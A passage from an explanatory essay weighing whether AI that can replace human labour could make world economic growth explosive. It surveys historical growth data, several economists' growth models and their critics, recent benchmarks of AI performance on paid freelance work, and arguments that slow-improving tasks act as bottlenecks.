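Around 1880 people in the richer countries began to have fewer children even as their incomes rose, a change called the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer instead of increasing the population. Capital and technology still responded to output, but on Davidson's account this was not enough to keep growth accelerating. Growth settled at a rate where the rising number of researchers offset the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas.

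Davidson attributes the end of the acceleration mainly to the demographic transition, though he remains uncertain. He used several growth models to test whether the increasing difficulty of finding new ideas could have ended it alone. In these models, growth kept accelerating despite that difficulty as long as population responded to output, and it stopped accelerating once population no longer responded, even if ideas were much easier to find.

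On this account, electricity and computers left the growth rate unchanged because neither turned extra output into extra workers. As population growth slows this century, the number of researchers and incomes should also grow more slowly, unless something replaces the missing people. Davidson gives at least a 25% chance that by 2100 the world economy will double only every 50 years or so, growing about 1.4% a year.

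But most papers on very long-run growth, as Davidson acknowledges, instead describe a single change around the industrial revolution. In Gary Hansen and Edward Prescott's (2002) model, for example, technology improves until it is profitable for firms to switch to methods that need less land, and growth rises once. Such a model gives no reason to expect that replacing workers would make growth rise again.

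### One curve or separate jumps?

It is hard to decide between these explanations using the old data. Roodman's output figure for 10,000 BCE is an estimate of 4 million people multiplied by $400 each, a rough value for subsistence. For most of the series, then, "output" is mainly an estimate of population.

Ben Garfinkel, who reviewed drafts of Davidson's report, thinks growth may have sped up only once in recent millennia, in a slow acceleration between about 1500 and 1900. He also argues that new ideas were not the main source of growth before the industrial revolution. Davidson's analysis found signs of earlier acceleration, but he notes that Garfinkel's analysis was longer and reached a different conclusion. Davidson accepts that the data are so poor that growth could have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. If it was, the ideas feedback loop loses much of its support.

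One reply is that the projections barely depend on the doubtful figures. Roodman moved all the data points to the tops and then to the bottoms of their likely ranges, and the median projected date moved by less than five years. When Davidson dropped the oldest data, the model still put the probability of explosive growth by 2100 above 50% as long as the series began in 1300 or earlier. But these tests provide little evidence about what caused growth to speed up. Growth was once far slower than it is now, so a curve of this type will project more acceleration whether growth rose gradually or in one jump.

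Roodman's own checks count against a single smooth curve. When he fitted his model only to data up to 1700, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95% of the simulated paths. The model also underestimated output in 1870 and 1913, even when fitted to all the earlier data, and it has overestimated growth since 1990. Hanson's best-fitting hyperbola reached infinity in 2004. His model with three growth modes fits his data much better, with an average error of 1.7% against 10%, though it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has three.

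Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, another review of the report, suggests that several unrelated processes may have produced what looks like a single curve. He compares the curve to the size of living things, which stayed microscopic for billions of years and then increased faster and faster up to the dinosaurs. Extending that trend would predict animals tall enough to reach the moon by now.

### Davidson's estimate and its critics

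Davidson gives more than a 30% chance that sufficiently capable AI will arrive in time to cause explosive growth by 2100, and more than a one-third chance that it would then do so. Multiplying these gives a probability of at least 10%. Elsewhere the same report puts the probability at about 30%, which suggests that neither figure is precise. Only the one-third chance is a judgement about economics, and the estimate for AI's arrival dates from 2021.

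Davidson acknowledges that two of his reviewers think explosive growth is much less likely than he does. One of them, Benjamin Jones, calls 30% growth "very unlikely" and objects to how the report uses history. Davidson reasons that if growth could rise tenfold from 0.3% to 3%, it might rise tenfold again. Jones answers that the ratio depends on a starting figure nobody knows. If growth was once 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite. The increase in percentage points is far more certain, and it is only about 3. Going from 3% to 30% would take a further increase of 27 points, which no economy at the frontier of technology has ever achieved.

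Davidson replied with an imaginary debate between two economists in 1600. One says that growth has already risen tenfold, to 0.3%, and might do so again. The other says that history shows only that growth can rise by 0.3 percentage points, and that 3% would be absurdly fast. The second economist turns out to be wrong. The example shows that counting in percentage points can mislead, but it works partly because we know what happened next. An economist who in 1900 expected another tenfold rise would so far have been wrong.

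Jones also pointed out that 25 years of 30% growth would make people roughly 1,000 times as rich, whereas average income in the United States today is only about 100 times what a person needs to survive. Davidson answered that much of past progress had gone into feeding more people, so average income understates that progress. Jones accepted that his comparison may have been overstated and said that a decade of such growth seemed more plausible. He remained skeptical about longer periods, since a century at 30% would multiply income by 250 billion. He expects slow tasks and political resistance from displaced workers and owners to hold growth back well before then.

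Korinek's main worry was that GDP might not capture the growth. GDP counts what people consume and invest, but much of what AI systems would use, such as energy and server maintenance, counts as an intermediate good. The machines' own economy could therefore expand enormously while measured output hardly changed. A forecast of explosive growth in world output could then fail even if the technology did everything its supporters expected.

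### What odds to start from

We can turn the steady record into rough odds with Laplace's rule: after *n* trials without a success, the chance of success on the next is 1 in (*n* + 2). Charles Jones's list of inventions that left US growth unchanged has five entries, from electric light to the internet. That gives the next invention a 1 in 7 chance of permanently raising the growth rate. A list of twenty would give 1 in 22. The chance of a tenfold rise must be lower still, but how much lower depends on which inventions the list's author chooses to include.

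The long record is no easier to use. Davidson's data contain two tenfold increases in the growth rate in about 6,900 years, or roughly a 3% chance per century. Hanson counts doublings of output instead of years, and by that measure industry has lasted longer than hunting or farming did, so a new mode of growth looks due. Counting doublings makes sense if a larger economy finds new ways to grow more often, but that is close to the claim the record was supposed to test.

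Neither set of odds applies easily to a technology that could do nearly all human work. Throughout the period of steady growth, the supply of workers still depended on how many children people had, whatever was invented. If Davidson's account is right, none of those inventions could have restarted the acceleration, so their failure to do so is weak evidence about machines that could. The steady record counts for more if growth rose only once, for reasons specific to the industrial revolution. A supporter also can't just say that AI is different, because machines have been taking over human tasks since long before 1900, and growth in the richest countries has not risen since 1900. The supporter has to show that AI would replace people widely enough, in research as well as production, that extra output could again produce extra workers, this time in the form of AI.

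We also can't use the long record of growth to predict when machines that can replace human labour will arrive. Davidson argues that the conditions behind Roodman's curve ended around 1880 and would return only if such machines existed, so the curve's date of 2047 is not a forecast of when they will. Korinek agrees that past growth can't predict their arrival. Such a prediction would require evidence that technology has become steadily better at replacing labour over the past two centuries, and he finds no clear sign of this in the data.

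Someone who confidently rules out explosive growth also has to explain why growth cannot again rise far beyond its earlier range, as it has before. The past 150 years of steady 2% growth do not explain this, because they cover only the period since the last such rise.

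## What happens to growth if machines can do people's work?

If machines could do human work in general, investors could add workers as easily as they add equipment, so labour could be accumulated like capital. Hanson thought such machines would apply broadly enough to meet his condition. Whether they would also keep the return on capital high depends largely on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour.

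### Why more machines don't sustain growth today

Trammell and Korinek begin with today's economy, where σ is at or below 1. As the number of machines grows in such an economy, workers become the scarce input and each additional machine adds less to output.

The bakery equation shows how quickly this stops growth. Suppose a country's capital is worth three years of output and a tenth of that capital wears out every year. Saving 30% of output then just replaces what wears out. If people save 40% instead, capital builds up until it is worth four years of output, when replacing worn-out capital again takes everything they save. Output ends up 13% higher and stops growing, so the extra saving has a level effect.

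Rich countries have kept growing because technology makes each hour of work more productive, by about 2% a year, and capital keeps pace. Inventors have good reason to focus on making labour more productive, because the most profitable inventions tend to be those that get more out of the scarcer input.

### Machines as perfect substitutes

At the other extreme, machines can do everything that people do:

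Y = A × K + B × L

Here A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year, no longer TFP, and B is what one worker produces, also counted in machines. The thousandth machine adds as much as the first because it doesn't need a worker beside it, so the return on capital stays at A however much capital there is. In Hanson's 1998 model, the return on the marginal project had to stay high even when people saved almost as much as they ever would. This model meets that condition as long as A is high.

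In this example, A is 1, so each machine can build one copy of itself a year. People save 40% of output, and 10% of the machines wear out each year. The economy starts with 10 machines, and its workers produce 90 units a year. The last column shows what happens if A instead rises by 5% a year.

| Year | Machines | Output | Growth over the year before | Labour share | Growth if A rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
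| 0 | 10 | 100 | – | 90% | – |
| 1 | 49 | 139 | 39% | 65% | 41% |
| 2 | 100 | 190 | 36% | 47% | 42% |
| 5 | 363 | 453 | 33% | 20% | 47% |
| 10 | 1,672 | 1,762 | 31% | 5% | 60% |

With A fixed, growth settles at s × A − d, where s is the saving rate and d is the fraction of machines that wears out each year. Here that is 0.4 × 1 − 0.1, or 30% a year. Growth is higher in the first years because workers' savings buy machines too. Long-run growth is exponential even if no one invents anything after year 0. If A rises, growth is faster than exponential, as the last column shows. Inventors also have more reason to improve machines than to improve workers' productivity, because machines are now the plentiful input and no longer need labour to be useful.

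The labour share falls towards zero although nobody's pay is cut. Workers earn 90 units in both year 0 and year 10, but total output becomes almost eighteen times as large.

Wages need not stay flat. Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as existing workers, wages return to their old level once investment has caught up with the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers as a group gain from trading with them. So if σ is above 1 but machines are not perfect substitutes for people, wages can rise fast while the labour share vanishes. Wages can also fall, for example if investors build robots instead of the equipment that people use.

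Perfect substitution doesn't guarantee fast growth, however. If each machine could build only half a copy of itself a year, growth in the example would settle at 10%, and at a quarter of a copy it would stop. An argument for explosive growth has to defend a value of A as well as the claim that machines can replace people. (It also needs a saving rate, and 40% is high.)

### How cheap would machine workers have to be?

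A high A means that machines are cheap compared with what they produce. Erdil and Besiroglu calculated how cheap AI workers must be to bring growth above 30% a year without any technical progress. They used the bakery equation with figures for the US economy, and let investors buy AI workers as well as ordinary capital. An AI system that does the work of one average worker must cost no more than

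$150,000 × s^(10/7)

At a saving rate of 20%, the limit is about $15,000. At 10% it is $5,600, and at 30% it is $27,000.

They estimated that the actual cost was also about $15,000, the price of enough computer hardware to perform 10^15 operations a second, which is one estimate of what a human brain does. So explosive growth seemed possible at ordinary saving rates, if AI software could become as efficient as the brain. But the cost estimate covers only computing. A machine that lays bricks or repairs pipes also needs a body, and the same $15,000 would have to pay for it.

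Robots would become profitable at much higher prices. In another of Trammell and Korinek's models, investors can turn capital either into ordinary equipment or into robots that do any human job. They start to build robots when

K / L > P × α / (1 − α)

where P is the price of a robot and α is the capital share. Erdil and Besiroglu put the US capital stock at $70 trillion and the workforce at 165 million, which makes about $424,000 of capital per worker. With a capital share of 0.3, any robot that costs less than about $990,000 would pay, as long as it lasts as long as other capital.

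More expensive robots would take longer to become profitable. If capital per worker and wages keep rising by 2% a year, a $2 million robot becomes profitable in about 35 years and a $10 million robot in about 117. Trammell and Korinek conclude that full automation will probably come eventually even if robots never get cheaper, as long as someone can build them at some price.

Growth would not jump when full automation came, though, because robots that are only just worth buying earn the same return as other capital. Suppose that this return is 10%, Hanson's figure for 1995, and that general productivity raises it by 1.4% a year, the pace that gives 2% wage growth in the bakery equation. The return would take about 135 years to reach the 66% that Hanson's equations require for explosive growth. Companies could start replacing people in every kind of job when a robot cost $990,000, but on Erdil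 and Besiroglu's figures growth would not pass 30% until a robot cost about $15,000. Rising wages are a good reason to expect full automation eventually, but explosive growth this century would also require machines to get much cheaper.

### Hanson's model of machine workers

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, a paper from 2001, worked out what happens when the machines do get cheaper. He wanted a cautious estimate, so he assumed that doubling every input would raise output by only about 70%. Growth in his model is

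g = (T + h × n + m × q) / (1 − k − m)

T is growth in general technology, which he set at 1% a year. Human population growth, n, is 1.5%. The price of computers halves every two years, so q is about 35%. The other letters measure how much output depends on each input: h is 0.25 for human labour, m is 0.02 for computers and k is 0.5 for all other capital.

These values give growth of 4.3% a year. When computers can do any human job at a competitive price, they take over labour's part in production, so h falls to zero and m rises to 0.27. The formula then gives growth of 0.104 / 0.23, or 45% a year. That is an instantaneous rate, so output rises by about 57% over a full year.

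The first three rows of this table are Hanson's results. The last two come from putting other computer prices into his formula.

| Case | Growth rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| No machine workers | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machine workers | 45% | 18 months |
| Machine workers, but some jobs stay human (h = 0.05) | 31% | 27 months |
| Machine workers, with computer prices halving every four years | 25% | 34 months |
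| Machine workers, with constant computer prices | 4.3% | 16 years |

The last row matters most for judging the model. If computers don't get cheaper, machine workers don't change the growth rate, because diminishing returns in Hanson's model prevent machines from sustaining growth by copying themselves. For growth to exceed 30% a year, computer prices have to halve at least every 3.7 years. Trammell and Korinek's equation doesn't need falling computer prices, because doubling the number of machines doubles output.

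Hanson's model also assumes that every part of a machine worker gets cheaper as fast as computer hardware. That is fair for office work that runs on chips but doubtful for a robot's motors, joints and batteries, so the 45% figure probably applies better to an economy in which most valuable work is mental. The model also ignores wear and assumes that new capital can be used immediately, and both simplifications raise the growth rate it predicts.

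In a variation of the model, Hanson let technology improve with experience, so that faster production also meant faster progress. Reducing the human contribution from 0.25 to 0.241 then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months, and at 0.24 growth accelerated without limit. A model this sensitive to a change of one percentage point can't support a forecast, and Hanson based his main results on the steadier version.

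He also modeled machines taking over jobs one by one, starting where people have the smallest advantage. In his example, people's advantage over computers is three times as large in a job that is hard to automate (at the 75th percentile) as in an easy one (at the 25th). Machines would go from doing a quarter of all types of job to doing three quarters in four years. But this calculation assumes output per person is already growing by 22% a year.

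### Machines that make machines

Growth might speed up even if robots don't replace people everywhere. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, worked out what robots must be able to do for the economy to keep growing through investment alone. Their central condition is that robots and machinery can produce more robots without human help, which is called self-replication.

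In one example, an hour of human work can produce at most two hours of robot services, however much machinery there is. If a robot works 60% as fast as a person, each hour it spends making robots yields up to 1.2 robot-hours, so robots can multiply. At 40%, each hour yields at most 0.8 robot-hours, so the robots cannot replace themselves. The threshold is 50%, so robots can meet the condition while they are still much slower than people at building robots.

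Ray and Mookherjee prove that if the condition holds and some households are patient enough savers, income per person grows without limit, even if technology never improves. The labour share also goes to zero, as long as people don't spend a growing part of their income on things that humans make best. The theorem assumes that robots can do every task, although companies may find it cheaper to keep employing people for many of them.

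For growth alone, they note, self-replication has to hold for just one kind of capital good in an essential industry, together with the robots needed to make it "directly and indirectly". This is still demanding because a robot contains chips, motors and metal, so the condition extends to chip factories, machine-tool makers and mines.

Growth that continues without limit can also be slow. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which machines build machines on their own, but making consumer goods still requires people. If consumer goods follow the bakery equation and the number of machines grows by 40% a year, consumption grows by about 11%. If machine-building accounts for a quarter of all spending, total output grows by about 18%, which would be extraordinary but not explosive. For consumption to grow by 30% a year, the number of machines would have to multiply by 2.4 every year. And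 if σ is below 1 in consumer industries, consumption can grow only as fast as technology makes workers more productive, as it does now.

So automating the capital-goods industries alone could raise growth far above anything in the past 150 years. But explosive growth would require either extremely fast replication or machines that can also replace most people in the rest of the economy.

### How much paid work can machines do now?

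All these routes require machines that can do both physical and mental work, cost less than the people they replace, and can produce more machines. Results from the past few months are more relevant to some of these requirements than to others.

The best evidence on mental work comes from the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI systems on 240 real assignments from the freelance platform Upwork. The assignments include floor plans, advertisements, data analysis and audio editing, and took people 29 hours on average. Human judges compare each result with the paid freelancer's work. In October 2025 the best AI system matched or beat the freelancer on 2.5% of the assignments. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), a Dutch news article. The next best model reached 21.3%.

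The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported a record score of 15.8% for AI systems in July. It also found that the systems succeeded no less often on assignments that take people longer. But the test includes only work that people can do entirely on a computer, and it leaves out conversations with clients and projects that last for months.

Whole jobs are also harder to automate than single tasks. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. The leading models scored 65% on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong tested the newest models, and none met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). An employer who gets two thirds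 of a job done still needs someone to do the rest, and whether that remaining work holds back the whole economy depends on how essential it is.

The figures on cost are mixed. The 240 assignments were worth about $140,000, or nearly $600 each, though half of them paid $200 or less. In the July tests, the Center for AI Safety let its best model spend up to $150 on each attempt. Since 15.8% of attempts succeeded, an acceptable result could cost as much as $950, more than freelancers charged on average. With the same spending limit and a 41.3% success rate, it would cost at most about $360.

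Someone also has to check which attempts succeeded. The Center for AI Safety's automated judge overstated the success of two newer models by a factor of two to three, so people still do the grading. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that the price of Fable 5.2 is already too high to justify for many tasks. AI labour is therefore cheaper than human labour for some computer work, but this is far from the general replacement of human labour in the growth models.

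Freelance work so far also shows people and AI working together. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with Upwork, found that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours of work. We would expect this if AI still complemented freelancers, but the evidence is weak because clients who use AI instead of hiring anyone may never post a project.

There is much less evidence that machines can do physical work. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, by thezvi, quotes a company statement in which Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 controlling robots that solve a puzzle cube, unscrew a bottle cap and draw a picture. The model had not been trained for some of the robot tasks it performed. On a test with a simulated two-armed robot, it did better than most AI systems built specifically to control robots. This suggests that progress in general AI carries over to robots, so physical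 skills may not need decades of separate work.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 has gone further into paid work, sorting parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is still one failure in 25 on a single task in an orderly factory, whereas plumbing, nursing and construction require a robot to cope with a different place every day. The figure also doesn't measure the robot's speed or its cost per part.

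None of these tests measured whether machines can produce more machines. Such a test would need to measure how much of the human labour in a robot's whole supply chain could be done by robots, and how long a robot would take to produce enough to pay for its own replacement. In the 2025 revision of their paper, Trammell and Korinek report that one of them had examined the supply chains for robots and computer equipment and found little evidence that self-replicating capital was driving growth. That work predates the jump from 2.5% to 41.3% on freelance assignments, but better performance at a computer does not by itself make a robot cheaper to build.

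## Can a few slow tasks hold back the whole economy?

AI has improved much faster at computer work than at physical work. So for some years, machines may do some tasks almost perfectly and others hardly at all. Hanson wrote in 1998 that the slowest-improving input eventually limits production. Economists have since developed that idea into a detailed argument against explosive growth, or at least against it happening soon.

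### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

Playing a string quartet takes four musicians as long today as it did two centuries ago. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol used this kind of example to explain why some services keep getting more expensive. Factory workers produced more every year and earned more, so orchestras had to raise pay too or lose their players. Concerts therefore became more expensive compared with factory goods, an effect economists call Baumol's cost disease. If people keep buying services that improve slowly, a growing share of spending goes to them, and growth in the whole economy falls towards the rate at which those services improve.

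A single small part can also limit everything else. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber O-ring seals too brittle to stop a leak. According to Conversable Economist, the accident partly inspired a 1993 model by Michael Kremer. Tasks that are essential to output are called weak links, or bottlenecks.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied the idea to AI in 2019. They divided production into tasks that either people or machines can do, and considered the case where σ across tasks is below 1, which makes the tasks complements. This σ is different from the one between capital and labour. In a bakery, a mixer can completely replace kneading by hand, but no amount of kneading replaces baking. Jones and Tonetti (2026) build on that model in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* As they summarise it, bottlenecks may hold growth back,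 but growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in making both goods and ideas.

Weak links might also explain why growth stayed so steady through a century of automation. When machines take over a task, capital's share of income rises. As the machines improve, the task becomes cheap and capital's share falls again. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu showed in 2024 that these two effects can cancel out, which keeps growth constant while machines take over more work.

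### How much could perfect machines add?

Suppose that machines did some tasks infinitely well and nothing else changed. The gain is easiest to see when σ is 0.5, because the arithmetic is then the same as adding up the times for each part of a journey. A delivery van's round trip takes three hours, with two hours of driving and one on a ferry. Even if the ferry crossing took no time, the van would still have to drive for two hours, so it could make at most 50% more trips.

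For other values of σ, divide all tasks into two groups that produce Y₁ and Y₂, with weights w₁ and w₂ for their importance. Total output Y then follows

1/Y^z = w₁/Y₁^z + w₂/Y₂^z, where z = (1 − σ)/σ

With σ at 0.5, z is 1 and the terms add up like the hours of the trip. Where firms compete, each term's fraction of the total equals that group's cost share, the fraction of spending that goes to it. If machines do the first group infinitely well, Y₁ becomes infinite and its term disappears. If that group's cost share was c, the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − c of its old value. Output is therefore multiplied by

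(1 / (1 − c))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti apply this formula to software, which is about 2% of US output, and to all the work a person could do remotely at a computer. They assume such work is half of all labour, and so a third of GDP. The table's last row covers machines that do all but 5% of the work, measured by cost.

| Tasks that machines do infinitely well | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
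|---|---|---|---|
| Software (c = 2%) | +0.9% | +2% | +6% |
| Half of all labour (c = 33%) | +19% | +50% | +238% |
| Nearly everything (c = 95%) | 3.6 times | 20 times | 8,000 times |

The software row covers only the tasks that software does today, so it shows only that better software is worth little by itself. AI programmers could be worth more if the cheap software they wrote also let machines take over other tasks, because c would then be larger.

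All these gains are level effects, but the larger ones could look explosive for a while. If the economy grew to 3.6 times its old output over five years, the gain would add about 29% a year. Combined with ordinary growth of 3%, that would bring total growth to about 33% a year, which meets the definition of explosive growth. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at the last 5% of the work. Spread over twenty years, the same gain would add less than 7% a year.

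Ten explosive years in a row require a tenfold gain. To achieve that, machines would have to do 90% of all work infinitely well if σ is 0.5, and 99.5% if σ is 0.3.

### What if the freed workers move?

The formula holds fixed the number of workers in tasks that aren't automated and treats the people whose work was automated as idle. An accountant who retrains as an electrician therefore adds nothing to output in this calculation, even though electricians would now be one of the weak links.

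The total gain is much larger if the workers AI replaces move to other tasks. Suppose AI takes over all the work people do at computers, which is half of all labour, and everyone who did it moves to the other half and is just as productive there. The remaining human tasks then get twice as many workers. With σ at 0.3, the total gain rises from 19% to about 48%.

The effect is even larger when little human work remains. Workers now earn about two thirds of all income. If they all moved into the last 5% of tasks, those tasks would have about 13 times as much labour. Output would then be 48 times as large instead of 3.6 times, which is enough for fifteen years of growth at 29% a year.

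If everything that went into the automated tasks could spread evenly over the remaining tasks, the exponent in the formula would rise from σ/(1 − σ) to 1/(1 − σ). Jones and Tonetti use this larger exponent in the same paper for a simple case where people are equally good at every task. So 19% is a fair estimate of what perfect office AI would add before anyone changes jobs, but the gain could be larger once people do.

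Real workers would gain less than these figures suggest, because many would be worse at their new jobs and retraining takes years. But workers can quickly make a similar shift between tasks within the same job. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. There are now more radiologists, and they earn more. Jones attributes this to the many things radiologists do besides reading scans.

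### How hard is it to replace one task with another?

The results depend heavily on σ. With half of all labour automated and nobody changing jobs, the gain is 19% if σ is 0.3, about 158% if it is 0.7, and more than 3,700% if it is 0.9. Jones and Tonetti have no direct estimate of σ across tasks, and they lowered their value from 0.5 in the January 2026 draft to 0.3 in the March draft. In a July reply on the blog Bayesian Investor, Peter McCluskey gives the value as 0.2, apparently from a later version.

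Estimates of σ, which measures how easily one task can substitute for another, come mainly from studies of how easily capital replaces labour. A survey by Gechert and colleagues supports an average of 0.3, Alwyn Young estimates 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimate 0.5 to 0.7. When wages rise, companies can use less of the tasks that people do and can give some of those tasks to machines. The studies measure both responses together, but σ across tasks includes only the first, so these estimates should be upper limits on it.

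That is a good reason to doubt values like 0.9, but it doesn't justify choosing 0.3 in particular. The January draft cited the same survey for a median near 0.5. All these estimates come from economies in which one input became somewhat cheaper or more plentiful than another. The formula applies them to tasks that cost nothing, which is far outside the range the studies covered.

Computing power has grown enormously, yet the share of US business income that goes to computers fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. An input's share falls as it becomes plentiful only if σ is below 1, so Jones and Tonetti take this as further support for weak links.

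In a rough calculation where a dollar buys 30% more computing every year, computing becomes about 700 times cheaper in 25 years. With σ at 0.3 and computers doing the same tasks throughout, their share would have dropped from 4.3% to about 0.04%, but it fell only to 3.0%. Either σ is about 0.95, or it is lower and computers kept taking over new tasks, which raised their share again. The second explanation is surely at least partly right, since people use computers for far more than they did in 2000. New uses can only raise the share, so the fall is good evidence that σ is below 1, but it is compatible with almost any value from 0 to 0.95.

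It may also be wrong to use a single σ for the whole economy, because a σ below 1 makes every task a weak link. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* lists professional sport among the tasks that people may keep for decades, but steel production doesn't depend on sport. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses a definition by the economist Pascual Restrepo that lets tasks differ in this way. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the task does too, or when the value of one more unit of it grows without limit. This may be true of only some human tasks. Sport could slow measured growth if people spent a growing share of their income on it as they got richer, but it wouldn't stop factories from building more factories.

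### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also used weak links to explain past growth. In their model, a company gives a task to a machine as soon as the machine becomes as cheap as a worker. The switch saves nothing at first because the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves much faster than the worker would have.

This splits the growth of TFP into two parts:

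TFP growth = baseline + capital share × machines' lead

The baseline is how fast people improve at their tasks, plus productivity growth from all other sources. The machines' lead is how much faster machines improve than people, in percentage points a year. To separate the two, Jones and Tonetti need to know how quickly machines have taken over human tasks. No statistical agency records this, so they asked ChatGPT to estimate it.

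The researchers had the Deep Research tool list 100 to 150 essential tasks for each industry. Each task had to be one that people could do in principle and that existed both in 1950 and today. The tool then estimated what percentage of each task machines performed in each decade, and the researchers averaged the answers. For US private business, the average estimate rises from 33% in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks each year.

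When machines take over tasks, the same workers can concentrate on fewer of them. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, automation at 1.7% a year raises labour productivity by about 2.4% a year through this effect. Measured labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year, so baseline growth, meaning growth from other sources, was at most −0.1%. Total TFP growth was 1.2% a year and the capital share averaged 35%, which implies that machine productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than this baseline. The gap was at least 3.2 points in each of the five industries that Jones and Tonetti examined separately.

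A baseline near zero seems plausible because it excludes gains from better education and better tools. Jones and Tonetti suspect that today's graduates are not much better at inverting matrices without a computer than graduates were in 1950.

They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but taken over no more tasks. The tasks machines already did would have become so cheap that the capital share fell almost to zero. At least 87% of TFP growth would have disappeared, compared with 28% in farming. So most of the growth came from giving machines more tasks rather than from improving them at the tasks they already had.

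The result is sensitive to the assumptions, as these figures for private business show:

| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.3, automation half as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, at most (% a year) | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 1.1 |
| Machines' lead, at least (points a year) | 2.2 | 3.6 | 6.2 | 0.1 |
| TFP growth lost by freezing automation, at least | 57% | 87% | 134% | Not reported |

A loss of 134% means productivity would have fallen. The last column matters more, because if machines took over tasks only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, their lead could be as small as 0.1 points, and the accounting would no longer show that automation contributed much. The headline result therefore depends on one unverified set of answers from a language model. The printed instructions for the car industry even refer to "the fraction of farms" that had automated a task. Jones and Tonetti called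 this measure the key weak link in their results in January, and in March they still planned to refine the instructions and repeat the exercise many times.

### Simulating the next century

To project the future, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, new ideas improve machines, and better machines take over more tasks, including research tasks. Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. In the first, AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improved 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people did.

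| | AI continues the past | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines' lead over people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth per person at the start, in 2020 | 2% | 4.2% |
| Growth per person later | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| Strength of feedback (Φ) | 0.95 | 2.06 |

In the slow version, AI continues past trends, and people in 2060 are only 13% richer than they would have been with constant growth. In the fast version, income becomes infinite around 2060, unless people must always do some essential tasks. Jones revised the figures slightly in slides from May 2026. The slow version is almost unchanged, and growth in the fast version reaches 13% by 2040.

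Φ measures how strongly growth feeds on itself when the human share of tasks shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. If it is below 1, growth per person settles at

Φ × n / (1 − Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1% and Φ at 0.95, that is 19% a year. A Φ of 0.97 would give 32%, which is explosive. The distant future in this model therefore depends on differences far too small to measure, but the next few decades don't. When Φ is close to 1, growth rises so slowly that the economy takes a very long time to get near its final rate.

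In the fast version, Φ − 1 plays the same role as ε in the hyperbolic equation. With a starting rate of 4.2% and an ε of 1.06, that equation reaches a singularity in about 22 years. The full simulation takes around 40, because machines first have to take over the weak links. Growth would still become explosive in the 2050s, so in this version the weak links delay the explosion by about two decades but don't "tame" it, despite the paper's subtitle.

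Neither version is a forecast. The fast version starts in 2020 with growth at about twice the actual rate, so its dates are already doubtful. Jones calls his own view of AI's effects "inherently speculative" and expects much of it to prove wrong (quoted in Kling, 2026, *AI Links, 8/21/2026*).

Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future AI* also varies how automation ends. In the first case, machines eventually do every task. In the second, people keep 3% of tasks forever, and in the third, the human share shrinks towards zero. Growth explodes in the first case, after about two centuries according to a summary of a February talk (Balsinde, 2026). In the second, it eventually falls to 0.5% a year, the rate at which people improve. But if AI continues the past trend of automation, the three paths look the same for 75 years. For this century, how fast machines take over the tasks they can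 do therefore matters more than whether some tasks will always need a person.

### Will AI keep to the old pace?

The model can also show what pace explosive growth would need. If machines become plentiful enough to keep the capital share constant, output per person grows at roughly

people's improvement + x / (1 − σ)

where x is the fraction of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year. Growth of 30% a year is a continuous rate of about 26%. With people improving by 0.5% a year and σ at 0.3, x would have to be about 18%, more than ten times the historical 1.7%. With σ at 0.5, about 13% would be enough. Ten years at 18% would reduce the human share of tasks from 19% to about 3%. So machines would not have to do everything before growth became explosive, but they would have to take over the remaining work at a speed that no economy has come near.

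McCluskey expects growth of at least 30% by 2040 because he thinks robots will match people at general physical work around 2030. On Bayesian Investor, he argues that σ stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. Jones and Tonetti's model is consistent with this, since its growth explodes once machines can do every task. But they disagree with him about when that will happen. They give examples of work that people will probably do for at least several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia at night or rewiring a renovated building. McCluskey expects machines to be better than people by about 2030 at any of these jobs that growth depends on.

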